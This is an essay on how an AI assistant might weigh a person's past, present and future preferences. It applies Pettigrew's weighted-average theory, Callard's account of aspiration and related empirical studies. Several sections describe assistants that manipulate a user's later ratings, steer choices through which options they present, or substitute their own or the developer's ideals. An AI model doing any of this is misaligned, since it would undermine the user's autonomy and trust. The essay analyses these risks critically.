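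That paper covers only belief, and Hedden deals with action elsewhere. On his view, the assistant would ask whether the loan makes sense given what Alice wants and knows now. Neither the resolution she made last year to avoid debt nor her later self's disapproval would have any authority of its own, though the disapproval could be evidence. Hedden replaces the rule that people should defer to their own expected later beliefs with a rule that they should defer to anyone they regard as an expert. If most people who took out similar loans say they regret them, Alice can learn as much from that as from a forecast of her own regret. The rule also gives a sensible result for Bob, because the sceptical Bob has no reason to regard the conspiracy theorist he might become as an expert.

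### Does feeling connected make people patient?

Parfit's argument concerns what people may rationally care about. Psychologists have tested a related claim about behavior, that people are more patient when they feel connected to their future selves. Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky (2011) changed how stable people thought their identity was. According to *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a 2019 systematic review, people became more willing to wait for larger rewards whether the researchers told them that identity stays constant or only hinted at it.

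The review included 11 experiments that tried to strengthen people's connection to the future or to their future selves, and 10 of them increased patience. In one, by Kuo, Lee and Chiou, people who wanted to lose weight saw a slimmer version of themselves in virtual reality. They then made more patient choices than a control group, ate less ice cream in a taste test and more often picked a sugar-free drink as a reward.

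Ten successes out of eleven is weaker evidence than it seems, because journals publish successes more readily than failures. The experiments also used very different methods, including showing people lists of words about self-control, so they aren't repeated tests of Bartels and Urminsky's result.

It's also unclear that connectedness caused the increase in patience. *A test of a triadic conceptualization of future self-identification* separates feeling similar or connected to a future self from picturing it vividly and from feeling positive about it. It reports that researchers have used different labels for these components, and that only 26 of the 71 articles it reviewed measured similarity or connectedness. *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality* explains that a vivid picture can make a distant event seem nearer and more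 likely. Someone could therefore become more patient without feeling more similar or connected to her future self.

### Talking to a simulated future self

Researchers have begun to let people talk to an AI version of their future selves. In *Future You*, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 American adults aged 18 to 40 to four groups of 23. Participants described their lives and hopes. The system aged their photographs by 30 years, and the language model Claude 4 wrote memories for their older selves. Three groups then talked to these older selves for seven to ten minutes, one by text, one by voice and one with a moving face. The control group talked to a chatbot with a neutral voice.

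All three versions made people feel more continuous with their future selves than the control did, by 0.60 to 0.76 points on the questionnaire after adjusting for starting scores. The three did about equally well, though a trial with 23 people in each group could easily have missed a small difference. The gains came mainly from picturing the future self more vividly and, for text and voice, also from feeling more positive about it. Feelings of similarity to the future self, the measure closest to Parfit's connectedness, did not differ significantly between the groups.

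The abstract also reports improvements in emotional well-being and motivation over the control group, but these were not significant once the researchers adjusted for starting scores and the number of comparisons. In *Future You* (2024), young adults reported less anxiety after talking to an earlier version of the system. The newer trial relied on questionnaires given straight after the conversation, so it doesn't show whether anyone saved more or smoked less. Simpler methods have better evidence on behaviour. Albrecht and colleagues cite research in which bank customers who saw an aged picture of themselves were 16% more likely to pay into a retirement account.

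A simulation like this may help someone think about her future, but it gives the assistant no new evidence about what she will want. The older character repeats what the person wants now and adds details that the model has made up. One sample participant hoped to teach biology, and the system gave the older character proud memories of teaching it. People who found the character more persuasive also reported larger gains in continuity. An assistant that opposed Alice's loan could write an older Alice who regrets it, and one whose developer earned commission could write an Alice who treasures the trip.

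### Why the later self isn't a third party

The strongest objection to treating future selves as other people is that a person has to act as one agent. Christine Korsgaard argues in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* that people think of themselves as unified for practical reasons, whatever the metaphysics of personal identity. Alice may want to do many things, but she can do only one at a time, so she has to choose. Her plans require the same unity over time, since she can't choose to travel for a year without counting on herself to continue the trip in June.

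Critics of time-slice rationality make a similar point. A review of Hedden's book *Reasons Without Persons* gives the example of a degree, which a student can finish only if she sticks with a subject for several years. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that at least one requirement of rationality spans time, the requirement to fill in the details of partly made plans. Podgorski (2016) objects that reasoning itself takes time. Hedden accepts that people whose attitudes fluctuated wildly couldn't plan, but he thinks that people who are rational at each moment will mostly be consistent over time anyway. This is more plausible for beliefs, which evidence constrains, than for preferences. On Monday Alice might reasonably want to travel, and on Tuesday she might reasonably want to save money. If she acts on both preferences, she may lose the deposit on her trip and stay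 at home.

Responsibility raises the same difficulty. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought that all rights and obligations rest on strict personal identity. Parfit believed that one could defensibly agree with Reid and conclude that nobody deserves punishment for past crimes, or hold that psychological continuity is enough for responsibility. He found no argument that decided between these views. In practice, the lender gives Alice £20,000 because the law will still treat her as the person who signed when repayment is due. If her later self were a third party, Alice would have no authority to commit that self to a loan, a degree or a mortgage.

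The later self's wishes are also hard to represent because they depend on what happens now. As with the law firm and the music school, Alice may end up glad of whichever option she takes, and an assistant that helps her decide also helps determine which later self will exist. Carroll and colleagues, citing Parfit, doubt that any theory can establish what is best when preferences change like this. But almost any later self will want to be free of pain and able to pay her rent, and an assistant can represent those interests without guessing her later tastes.

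The assistant should raise the future self's likely wishes in the conversation, but it should refuse on that self's behalf only when there is a risk of grave and lasting harm. If Alice is considering a loan with repayments of £360 a month, the assistant could suggest that she put aside that amount for two months before she signs. She would find out what the repayments feel like, and if she went ahead she would have £720 towards the first two.

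## Combining preferences held at different times

Comparing Alice the lawyer with Alice the musician, as Bykvist suggests, doesn't settle how much her present and past wishes should count. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew developed a theory that can include all of them. He worked it out while struggling, for over a decade, to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that becoming a parent might change what he valued.

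Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares a person to a company whose members are all her past, present and future selves. The present self is its chief executive for now and decides on behalf of the rest. For each option, she considers the ways things could turn out. In each of them, she takes the rating that every self in that life gives to that life, multiplies it by that self's weight, and adds up the results. The weights in each life sum to 1. She then averages over the possible outcomes, according to how likely she thinks each one is, and picks the option with the highest score:

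score of a = Σₛ P(s given a) × Σᵢ αₛᵢ Uₛᵢ

Here s is one way things could turn out if she chooses a, P is her present estimate of the probability of s, Uₛᵢ is the rating her self at time i gives to her life in s, and αₛᵢ is the weight of that self.

Pettigrew averages only the ratings in this way and takes beliefs from the present self alone. All of Alice's selves want true beliefs, so none of them can complain if she relies on her best current estimate, but they could complain if she relied only on her present tastes.

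### The move in numbers

Suppose Alice is thinking of moving to another city. She now rates staying at 8 and moving at 4. Her later self will rate her life at 7 if she stays and at 9 if she moves. Let w be the weight given to her present self's ratings and 1 − w the weight given to her later self's.

- Staying scores 8w + 7(1 − w) = 7 + w.
- Moving scores 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w.

Moving scores higher than staying only if w is below one third, so the later self would have to count more than twice as much as the present one. At equal weights, staying scores 7.5 and moving scores 6.5.

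Pettigrew's main example has the same form. Aneri can become a conservation officer, which she rates at 5 now and later, or a police officer, which she now rates at 3. Police training would make her value conformity more, and she would then rate the police job at 10. If she gives no weight to her past selves, the police job scores higher when she gives her present self less than 5/7 of the total weight.

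The calculation leaves out how Alice would rate staying if she moved. Whether she rated it 2 or 10, moving would score the same. Pettigrew defends this with a choice between two menus. One offers a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, followed by the sorbet. The other offers a pill that makes you hate lemon sorbet, and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, followed by the ice cream. Either way you would prefer the ice cream to the sorbet, but the first menu is plainly better. He concludes that "I'll be glad I did it" is always the wrong test, even for Harman's choice between work and a film, because it judges both lives by the preferences you would have in only one of them.

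### Why an average?

Pettigrew's main argument for averaging is that a group's compromise shouldn't be further from its members' views than it needs to be. Suppose three friends rate a trip to the cinema at 3, 8 and 6, and a game of darts at 6, 9 and 3. A compromise of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts would be a bad one, because 6 and 4 would be closer to all three friends' ratings. Given a suitable measure of distance, any compromise that isn't a weighted average of the members' ratings has an alternative that is closer to everyone. Changing a weighted average always takes it further from at least one member.

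The argument works best for a group with fixed members, like the three friends. Alice's choice changes who is in the group, since the later self who moved will never exist if she stays. The argument therefore supports averaging the ratings within each life more strongly than it supports comparing the two averages.

Pettigrew thinks rationality hardly restricts how much weight each of a person's selves should get. His suggestions for setting the weights follow Parfit's idea that people have reason to care more about the selves to whom they are more closely connected. Besides shared memories and beliefs, Pettigrew counts shared values and the sacrifices one self has made that benefit another.

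Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that Pettigrew's theory gives little practical guidance. Pettigrew's example is Fernando, who can sign up now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that he will regret it when he retires. Pettigrew thinks he should sign up, because his present self deserves more weight than a distant self with different values. Burri imagines Fernanda, who now wants to spend the money on quirky portraits but will want to give it to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit to the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give her later self more weight because its values are morally better, and the theory allows this.

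This objection matters more for an assistant than for Fernanda. In the city example, whoever sets w can get either answer, so an assistant that chose the weight itself would be making Alice's decision. It could still use the calculation to tell her that, on her own estimates, moving makes sense only if she cares more than twice as much about how she will feel later as about how she feels now.

### Raising the later rating

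Suppose the assistant can persuade Alice, once she has moved, that old friends don't matter much, and that this raises her later rating from 9 to 12. Moving then scores 12 − 8w. At equal weights it beats staying by 8 to 7.5, although neither city has changed. An assistant that maximised this score would have a reason to change Alice's attachments. The same would be true if it maximised the sum of her satisfaction from moment to moment.

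Pettigrew recognises a version of this problem and calls it the Stoic objection. Suppose life under an oppressive government is worth 2 to each of Alice's past and present selves, while life in a freer country, which she could help to bring about, would be worth 4 to each of her past, present and future selves. If all three selves have equal weight, she should give up protesting and learn to like the government, provided her future self would then rate life under it above 8. Pettigrew finds this intolerable. He suggests that Alice might give no weight to selves with impermissible values, and less weight to any self whose values on matters relevant to the decision are far from her present ones.

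The second suggestion would help in the city example only if the weight fell fast enough. Staying still has equal weights and scores 7.5. If v is the weight of the later self who moved, and she rates the move at 12, moving loses as long as v is below 0.44. If the assistant can raise her rating to 20, v has to be below 0.22. Pettigrew expects the two effects to balance, so that a more extreme later self gets correspondingly less weight, but he gives no formula that guarantees this.

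Distance also doesn't depend on how the change came about. Alice may end up equally far from her present self whether she loves the new city because she made friends there or because the assistant talked her out of missing her old ones. In later work, Pettigrew applies his theory to nudges that change people's values. In such cases, an average works better than later approval alone, because her present rating of 4 still counts against the move. But a large enough rise in her later rating can outweigh it.

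### Whether the ratings share a scale

The calculation assumes that a 9 from the later Alice means more satisfaction than an 8 from the present one. The usual way to measure how strongly someone wants something is to see what risks they would take for it. If Alice is indifferent between getting an outcome for sure and taking a 70% chance of her best outcome with a 30% chance of her worst, the sure outcome lies 70% of the way up her scale. This method places outcomes on the scale of one self, but it doesn't show how the present Alice's scale compares with the later Alice's.

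One proposal scores each self's worst outcome 0 and its best 1. Pettigrew rejects it with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrifying ways for life to go. Each one becomes his new 0 and raises the scores of the outcomes above it, so his score for a lemon ice cream rises just because he has thought of a worse form of torture.

Another proposal is to look for things that Alice values just as much after the change as before. She may say that she likes chocolate ice cream as much as ever. But a complete description of a life in which she eats it also includes the city she lives in, which she now rates differently. At most, the gap in value between chocolate and vanilla has stayed the same. That gives her earlier and later scales a common unit, but it doesn't show how their zero points line up.

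That gap in the method can change which option wins. If we add 3 points to every rating Alice gives after moving, her preferences stay the same, but the 9 becomes a 12 and moving wins. In a fixed group, the extra points would raise every option equally and not change the result. Here they go only to moving, because the self who gives them exists only if Alice moves. So a developer who sees higher satisfaction scores after a move can't tell whether people are happier or just rate more generously.

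Pettigrew's solution is to compare a change over time with a difference at one time. Alice might judge that she values living by the sea more than she used to, and that the increase equals the difference in value she used to see between a flat with a garden and one without. Two independent judgements like this fix both the size of a point and the start of the scale. He thinks it is reasonable to expect people to make them. But they are easier to make after a change than before it, when an assistant needs them. The assistant could ask people who have already moved, and ignore differences of a point or two.

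### Desires she no longer has

So far the city example has ignored Alice's past selves. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to base a decision partly on what he wanted ten years ago. Richard Hare asked whether a classical scholar offered a job as an engine driver should give any weight to having wanted it as a small boy. Most people would say no. The case behind Derek's story is harder to dismiss because Parfit's wish to be a poet, though it had faded, had never depended on his continuing to want it.

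Parfit and James Griffin tested Brandt's view with a lifelong atheist who, terrified on his deathbed, wants a priest. If past values count for nothing, he should call one, which many people find hard to accept. Pettigrew agrees that the man shouldn't call one, but thinks he still holds his atheist values and is only tempted to act against them. Pettigrew contrasts him with a woman who finds God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on her way home. Few people would object if she called a priest, because her values really have changed.

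Pettigrew's own argument for counting past desires appeals to the sacrifices that past selves made. In his example, Blandine gave up time with her friends for years to practise music and study, so that she could support herself as a musician. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and decided to study physics, at a university that accepted her because of that work. Pettigrew compares her to a woman whose grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. He thinks the granddaughter is permitted to give that hope some weight, and that people who justly benefit from such sacrifices are sometimes obliged to.

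One weakness of the comparison is that the grandmother died still holding her hopes, while Blandine changed her mind. Pettigrew replies that each of Blandine's past selves also went out of existence still wanting to make music. Anyone who thinks, like Korsgaard, that a person has to act as one agent will find this unconvincing, because an agent who has reconsidered a project may drop it. Dale Dorsey's *Prudence and Past Selves* (2018) also defends the idea that people can benefit their past selves.

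Giving a past self even a small weight can change the result. Suppose Alice saved for six years to move, and her past self would rate moving at 10 and staying at 3. If her past self gets a weight of 0.2 and the other two selves get 0.4 each, moving scores 7.2 and staying 6.6, which reverses the result. An assistant with years of her messages could easily add her past self to its calculation without telling her. It should instead mention the old plan and let Alice decide whether it still matters.

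### Which selves belong in the group

The calculation is simple with two selves, but Alice may live for another fifty years. If each year counts equally, her present self gets about 2% of the weight, far below the one third at which the two options tie, so she should move. If the assistant instead divides her future into two long periods, her present self gets one third of the weight and the options tie. The result depends on how the assistant divides her future, even though nothing about Alice has changed.

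A plain average can also favour dying early. Ten years rated at 9 average 9, while the same ten years followed by twenty rated at 7 average about 7.7. Pettigrew assumes that every life under comparison contains the same number of selves and admits that a complete theory would have to drop this assumption. Until someone develops such a theory, an assistant shouldn't use an average to compare options that affect how long a person lives, such as medical treatments.

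### What carries over from voting

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a few modest conditions at once. The conditions are that the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, that no individual dictates the result, and that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

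Majority voting can also produce a cycle when the voters are one person's past, present and future selves. Suppose Alice's past self ranks London first, Leeds second and Bristol third. Her present self ranks them Leeds, Bristol, London, and her later self will rank them Bristol, London, Leeds whichever city she lives in. Two of the three selves prefer London to Leeds, two prefer Leeds to Bristol, and two prefer Bristol to London, so each city loses a majority vote to one of the others.

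If an assistant knows only what Alice chose at different times, it has only rankings to combine, so it faces Arrow's problem. Pettigrew shows that a weighted average of ratings can meet all of Arrow's conditions, because it also uses the strength of each preference. This works only if the ratings share a scale.

It also depends on setting the weights without looking at the ratings, which conflicts with his advice to give less weight to selves with distant values. Suppose the assistant suggests a third city, and Alice's selves disagree sharply about it. The later self then counts as more distant and gets less weight, so the recommendation might switch from moving to staying even if none of her selves wants the third city. An assistant could therefore steer her by choosing which options to mention.

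Carroll and colleagues are somewhat reassured that societies still hold elections despite such impossibility results. But voters exist before the votes are counted, and the winner doesn't normally create them.

### Rules about the whole history

An average also ignores how well Alice's selves do compared with one another, and the order in which things happen. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) proposes scoring a whole history instead of adding up separate steps. Some preferences can only be expressed this way. Someone who wants dessert after the main course isn't satisfied by a meal that serves dessert first.

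Their method measures how well each person has done so far, chooses when to check, and combines the results. In their example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten restaurants, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred kind of food. It then multiplies all the counts, as though each friend at each check were a separate person.

Suppose an assistant books twenty dinners for two friends, one who prefers Thai food and one who prefers Italian. After the tenth dinner and again after the twentieth, it counts how many dinners each friend has had in their preferred cuisine, and the score is the product of all four counts. If the assistant books ten Thai restaurants and then ten Italian ones, the counts are 10 and 0, then 10 and 10, so the score is zero. If it alternates, the counts are 5 and 5, then 10 and 10, and the score is 2,500.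 Checking only at the end would give both schedules the same score. Checking after every dinner would be too strict, because one friend always has a count of zero after the first dinner, so every schedule would score zero.

Klassen and colleagues designed this method for groups, but multiplying ratings also works for one person's selves at different times. In the city example, staying scores 8 × 7 = 56 and moving scores 4 × 9 = 36. Raising the later self's rating of moving to 12 increases its score to only 48, and the assistant would have to raise that rating above 14 for moving to win. Multiplying makes it harder, but not impossible, to offset one self's dissatisfaction by satisfying another. It still requires the selves' ratings to be on a common scale.

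Klassen and colleagues also warn that a system may gain by making people's preferences more alike, because similar preferences are easier to satisfy together. An assistant that had to please all of Alice's selves might discourage her from changing.

Memory matters for a different reason when the selves, or the people, differ in patience. Klassen and colleagues cite an argument by Silviu Pitis (2023) that combining their preferences generally requires a rule that depends on history. Suppose that for each day of delay, one self multiplies the value of money by 0.5 and another by 0.9. Averaging the two equally gives a weight of 0.7 for tomorrow and 0.53 for the day after. Together they therefore prefer £135 in two days, worth £71.55, to £100 tomorrow, worth £70. But if the assistant starts the calculation afresh tomorrow, it will prefer £100 at once to £135 a day later, which will then be worth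 £94.50. Neither self would reverse the plan alone, because each discounts at a constant rate, but the assistant does because its new calculation ignores when the plan began.

A rule about history could also count a rise in satisfaction only if the person agreed beforehand to that kind of change, which is the standard that separates Diana's trainer from Bob's feed. Klassen and colleagues don't discuss this. Such a rule would require a reliable record of the agreement, kept by someone other than the assistant.

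### An average or a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose a simpler protection, which is to give every self a veto. If doing nothing means staying, the present Alice vetoes the move because she rates it 4 and staying 8, however high her later rating is. The table compares the rules when the later self rates the move at 9 and when the assistant has raised that rating to 12.

| Rule | Later rating 9 | Later rating 12 | Main weakness |
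|---|---|---|---|
| Present self only | Stay | Stay | Ignores the self who will live with the choice |
| Later self only | Move | Move | The assistant can shape the judge |
| Equal-weight average | Stay (7.5 to 6.5) | Move (8 to 7.5) | Rewards influence, and someone has to set the weights |
| Product | Stay (56 to 36) | Stay (56 to 48) | A larger rise still wins |
| Veto for any self | Stay | Stay | Blocks large gains that cost one self a little |

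The veto works badly when a change would be only slightly worse for the present self. Suppose that learning Italian would be one point worse for the present Alice and ten points better for her later self. An average at almost any weights would favour it, as would most people, but the veto rules it out. However, the veto avoids the problem of finding a common scale.

The choice between them should therefore depend on who is making the trade. When Alice weighs her own interests over time, an average is the better guide, because she can set the weights and accept a loss now for a gain later. When the assistant would be imposing the loss, or changing the self who later approves of it, something closer to a veto is safer. The assistant can help Alice decide about the city by showing her the threshold of one third and how it changes if her estimates are wrong. It should use the 9 she would give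 without its persuasion, and its developer shouldn't reward it for raising that to 12.

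## Helping someone become who they want to be

Alice could roughly rate life in another city, because she already knows how much she values her friends and the sea. Now suppose she tells her assistant that she wants to learn to love classical music. She can't rate life as someone who loves it, because she doesn't yet know what such people hear in the music. A slow movement at a concert once affected her in a way she couldn't explain, but she has since fallen asleep during two symphonies. On Thursday evening she asks for the pop playlist she has enjoyed since school.

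In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) calls projects like this aspiration, because people work towards values that they don't yet fully hold. An aspirant partly appreciates something, senses that her appreciation is incomplete, and acts to improve it. Someone aspiring to love music does some of what a music lover does, but also things that no music lover would need to do, such as pinching herself to stay awake or promising to meet a friend at the concert hall so that she can't back out and see a film.

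Callard thinks aspirants act on a special kind of reason, which she calls proleptic (roughly, anticipatory). She told Richard Marshall in an interview that part of the reason appeals to the person as she is now. Alice, for example, might want a good grade in a music class, or want to seem cultured. The other part concerns what she will care about if she succeeds, which only her later self can see clearly. A true aspirant is embarrassed that the grade matters to her and is trying to outgrow that motive.

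Paul Katsafanas's *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (2019) describes two students from one of Callard's examples. Brad takes a music class for the grade and would be happy to get it without understanding any music. Jane wants the grade too, but she would turn down a method that earned it without bringing her closer to appreciating music. An assistant could learn something about what Alice wants by offering her a similar choice. If it gave her a page of clever remarks about Brahms and she was delighted and stopped listening to his music, she probably wanted to seem cultured. She is entitled to want that, and it is much easier to help with than learning to appreciate music.

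### Ambition, self-control and drift

Callard distinguishes aspiration from ambition, in which someone pursues a goal whose value she already grasps. A person who wants to make a million dollars, and knows what she wants it for, will understand the goal the same way after she reaches it. Ambition can turn into aspiration, as when someone enters a career for the salary and finds more to the work than she knew.

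Self-control also differs from aspiration. Someone who values her health may join a gym hoping to come to enjoy exercise, and Callard calls this self-cultivation because it serves a value the person already has. Callard accepts that a smoker's resolution to quit can bind him later, when he is tempted, because he was better placed to judge when he made it. Alice, however, knows more about classical music after twenty concerts than she did when she made her plan. If she then says that it isn't for her, her old instruction to keep playing symphonies has much less authority than a diet rule would.

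Callard contrasts the aspirant with a man who had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager. Under pressure from his parents he went into computing and then investment banking, and one day he left to go to clown school. He needed courage, and perhaps practical help, but he had little to learn about what he wanted, whereas an aspirant needs other people to help her understand what she wants. If an assistant treats Alice like the banker and tells her to follow her heart, she will go back to the pop playlist.

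Changes that just happen to someone don't count as aspiration either. Callard excludes the young traveller who goes to Europe to "find herself" with nothing specific in mind. A streaming service might slip a little more Mahler into Alice's playlist each week until she liked it, but she would have done none of the work of learning to like it. *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, contrasts aspiration with taking a drug to reduce a craving, where a person acts on herself for the sake of something she already wants. Callard suspects that nobody can acquire a value entirely passively, though she admits she doesn't yet have an argument for this.

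### Why the other targets fail Alice

If the assistant always serves Alice's present wish, it abandons her project, since on most evenings she will prefer something she already enjoys. Asking what Alice would want now if she were fully informed doesn't help either. She could learn everything about sonata form and still be bored, because she lacks a way of hearing the music.

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised the general problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as having a child, teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Nobody can estimate the value of such a life beforehand by imagining it. Callard answers that people rarely change all at once. Thomason's review of *Aspiration* describes prospective parents who imagine, read, and spend time with other people's children, and who decide partway through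 a longer change. Alice can likewise learn about concerts by going to a few, without committing to much. This helps less with children, because a weekend with a nephew shows little of what parenthood is like and having a child is irreversible.

Callard gives the later self a good deal of authority. Her argument starts from a dilemma she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If Alice's new value follows from the values she already has, she hasn't really changed, and if it doesn't, it came from luck or from other people, so she hasn't changed herself. Callard replies that the dilemma assumes the earlier self sets the standard for the later one. She thinks the later self sets it. The aspirant looks up to the person she is trying to become and judges her present efforts by that person's standards, as far as she understands them.

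This is a sensible account of how Alice can guide herself, but it would be a dangerous rule for an assistant. An assistant with enough influence could lead Alice to love opera, jazz or cryptocurrency, and in each case she would approve of how she got there. Callard's account doesn't allow this, because she holds that helpers can support an aspirant's own work but not replace it. Requiring the person's own work would also have protected Derek, the reluctant poet, who had done none. The drawback is that some people who haven't started would welcome a push, though they can ask for one.

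When Alice is aspiring, the assistant should serve the project she is working on, as she understands it so far, and let her revise it as she learns.

### Is there anything special about aspiration?

Katsafanas accepts that people try to acquire new values, but he sees no need for a new kind of reason to explain it. He once hated running and wanted to enjoy it. He liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge, and those ordinary desires gave him enough reason to run. Running then became less painful, he noticed pleasures in it that he had missed, and his reasons to run grew, so he had sufficient reason at every stage.

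He also questions the claim that Jane's two motives, because they don't simply add up, require a special two-sided reason. A skilled athlete wants to win and also wants opponents who might beat him. Neither wish alone describes him, since he wouldn't enjoy defeating children at his sport or playing with his shoes tied together, yet his motive isn't mysterious. Jane has only a vague idea of what she is after, but most people understand their goals only partially. She can say that music seems valuable to her and that people she respects love it, which is an intelligible reason to take a class.

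A related objection is that Alice's aspiration is just a second-order desire to love music. Callard replies that approving of a desire doesn't create it. Alice might conclude that she ought to love music, given everything else she cares about, and still not love it. Callard also argues that Alice's dissatisfaction with her motives is an attempt to acquire a desire, not another desire. A defender of the simpler view could accept all this and say that the second-order desire gets Alice to the concert hall, where she comes to love music by listening to it.

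Ben Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, agrees that Callard has found something real but thinks her theory is "more baffling than enlightening". In his view, the aspirants she describes respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them. This is the most useful criticism for an assistant. People who come to love music usually enjoy some of it early on, as Alice enjoyed one slow movement. If she had enjoyed nothing after several months, she might only admire the idea of being a music lover.

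Katsafanas seems right that ordinary desires can explain most of Alice's behaviour, but the assistant doesn't have to settle the dispute, because her present description of the goal is provisional on either account. If the assistant records her goal as "learn to love classical music" in January and measures her against it in December, it has misunderstood what she asked for.

### Choosing worthier things for later

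People choose differently for a future self. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) studied choices between "vices", which give a small benefit now but a large drawback later, and "virtues", which do the reverse. Participants chose from a list that included both light films and serious ones, such as *Schindler's List*. According to the usually cited figures, light films made up more than half of the choices for the same evening, 37% of those for a later date, and 29% of those for a date later still.

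Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, found a similar pattern in four months of records from an online DVD rental service. The same customers kept films they felt they should watch, such as documentaries, significantly longer than films they simply wanted to watch, such as action films. About 12% of the time, customers who rented one film before another returned the second one first. The probability of this was 1.3% higher when the first film was the worthier of the two, which is a small effect. The difference in how long customers kept the two kinds of film shrank as they gained experience with the service, which the researchers take as a sign that people can learn about their own present bias.

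Neither study shows that anyone was aspiring. Someone with a documentary on the shelf might be trying to care about history, might already care but be tired on weekdays, or might like to think of himself as a person who watches documentaries. The researchers also decided which films counted as worthy. An assistant that did the same with Alice's music would be applying its developer's taste.

### Feeds built on stated ideals

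Developers can ask people for their ideals and base recommendations on the answers. In a 2023 experiment with 6,488 people, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues tailored recommendations to some people's actual preferences and to others' ideal ones. The second group clicked somewhat less but felt better off, thought they had spent their time better and were willing to pay more for the service. In 2025, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let social media users set how much weight their feed should give to values such as tradition or caring for others. Users built feeds that matched their chosen values and differed a good deal from feeds based on engagement.

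These results are encouraging for people who know what they want and keep clicking on something else, but they are weaker evidence about Alice. Someone who can move a slider to the right setting already understands the value fairly well, and neither experiment followed people for long enough to see whether their tastes changed. A system for aspirants would also have to adapt as users' understanding of their goal improves, which a fixed setting can't do.

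### What the assistant can do

Callard describes two mistakes teachers make, and an assistant can make both. One is to treat students as children in whom the teacher plants the right preferences. The other is to treat them as customers who already know what they want from their education. She would rather be a "supportive environment" in which students are in charge of a search they can't yet fully explain.

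The assistant should start by asking Alice to describe her aspiration in her own words, including what drew her to it. "I want to hear what I heard in that slow movement" is more useful than "appreciate the classics", because it suggests where to start. The assistant can also ask whom she would like to learn from. Katsafanas notes that Callard's aspirants all have people to copy, and a friend who loves the music can show Alice things she wouldn't get from a description. If she aspires to something nobody around her values, the assistant has less to offer and should say so.

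The next consideration is difficulty, since a ten-minute movement that she finishes will probably do more for her than a symphony she sleeps through. The assistant might tell her one thing to listen for, play the piece twice, and move to longer works when she starts asking for them. Callard compares good help to holding a child's bicycle and letting go as the child learns to balance. Something has gone wrong if the assistant still chooses every piece after a year.

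The assistant should play the pop songs on Thursday evening. Alice can take an evening off without giving up her aspiration, and she never asked the assistant to restrict what she listens to. If she has asked for encouragement, it can offer one short piece first and play the pop songs if she declines.

Callard points out that aspirants can't confidently judge their own progress, so asking Alice "How is it going?" won't tell the assistant much. It can instead ask what she noticed this time that she hadn't before, and whether she has listened to anything without a reminder. Needing fewer tricks to stay awake is a good sign, even if she still can't say what she likes.

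Alice may also decide to stop. According to Callard, an aspirant can't be sure that she wants the value until she has acquired it, so Alice may give up because of what she has learned. Aspirants also lose things. Some people see their indifference to classical music as part of being unpretentious, and Alice may miss being that kind of person. The assistant can ask once, on a day when she is rested, whether she wants a break or an end to the project. If she wants to end it, the assistant should stop suggesting symphonies and never describe the months she spent on them as a failure.

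### When the ideal belongs to the assistant

In *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, the next chapter of her book, Callard argues that people can aspire only to something of real value, because nobody can learn to see a value that isn't there. On her view, nobody can aspire to be a gangster. An assistant that adopted this as a rule would have to decide which goals are worthless, and it would probably favour whatever its training had taught it to admire. It should instead help Alice with any goal she is working towards, and treat a dangerous one like any other dangerous request.

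Even then, an assistant can replace Alice's ideal with its own without anyone intending it. Several signs should worry Alice or a developer:

- The assistant suggested the goal, and she can explain its appeal only in the assistant's words.
- Users who arrived with different interests end up with much the same ambitions, such as rising early and reading classics.
- Check-ins count more listening as progress and less as a lapse, and never ask whether the goal is still right.
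- The assistant makes the alternatives harder to reach, for instance by leaving pop out of its suggestions or calling it junk.
- Alice needs as much help after a year as she did in the first week.

The last sign may only mean that she finds the music hard. No single user can see the second sign, so the developer has to look for it by comparing the goals many people bring to the assistant with their goals a few months later.

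## What it means to endorse something on reflection

Knowing more facts might change what Alice buys, though it wouldn't have made her enjoy a symphony. Her assistant orders her groceries every week, including a pack of the cheapest chicken. She has often said she hates cruelty to animals but has never looked into how those chickens live. The assistant could order the usual pack, tell her about the farm, or switch to a more expensive brand without telling her, because she would want that if she knew.

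A person reflectively endorses what they would approve of after informed, unhurried and unmanipulated thought. Many philosophers have defined a person's good in roughly this way. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains the appeal of this view with two people who are wrong about what would benefit them. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, and a man has no wish to eat pineapple though he would love it if he tried it.

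### Three versions of the informed self

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt tests a present desire by asking whether the person would still have it after repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant facts to mind. He calls this process cognitive psychotherapy. Someone who fears all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose the fear if he often reminded himself how few dogs bite. For Alice, the test is whether she would still want the cheap chicken if she regularly pictured the shed it came from.

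But a vivid thought can remove a desire without showing that the desire was irrational, as when someone pictures digestion at every meal and loses his appetite. David Velleman argued in 1988 that the same fact also moves people differently depending on how they represent it. A film of the shed might put Alice off chicken when a table of mortality rates would not, and Brandt needs a reason to prefer one representation to the other.

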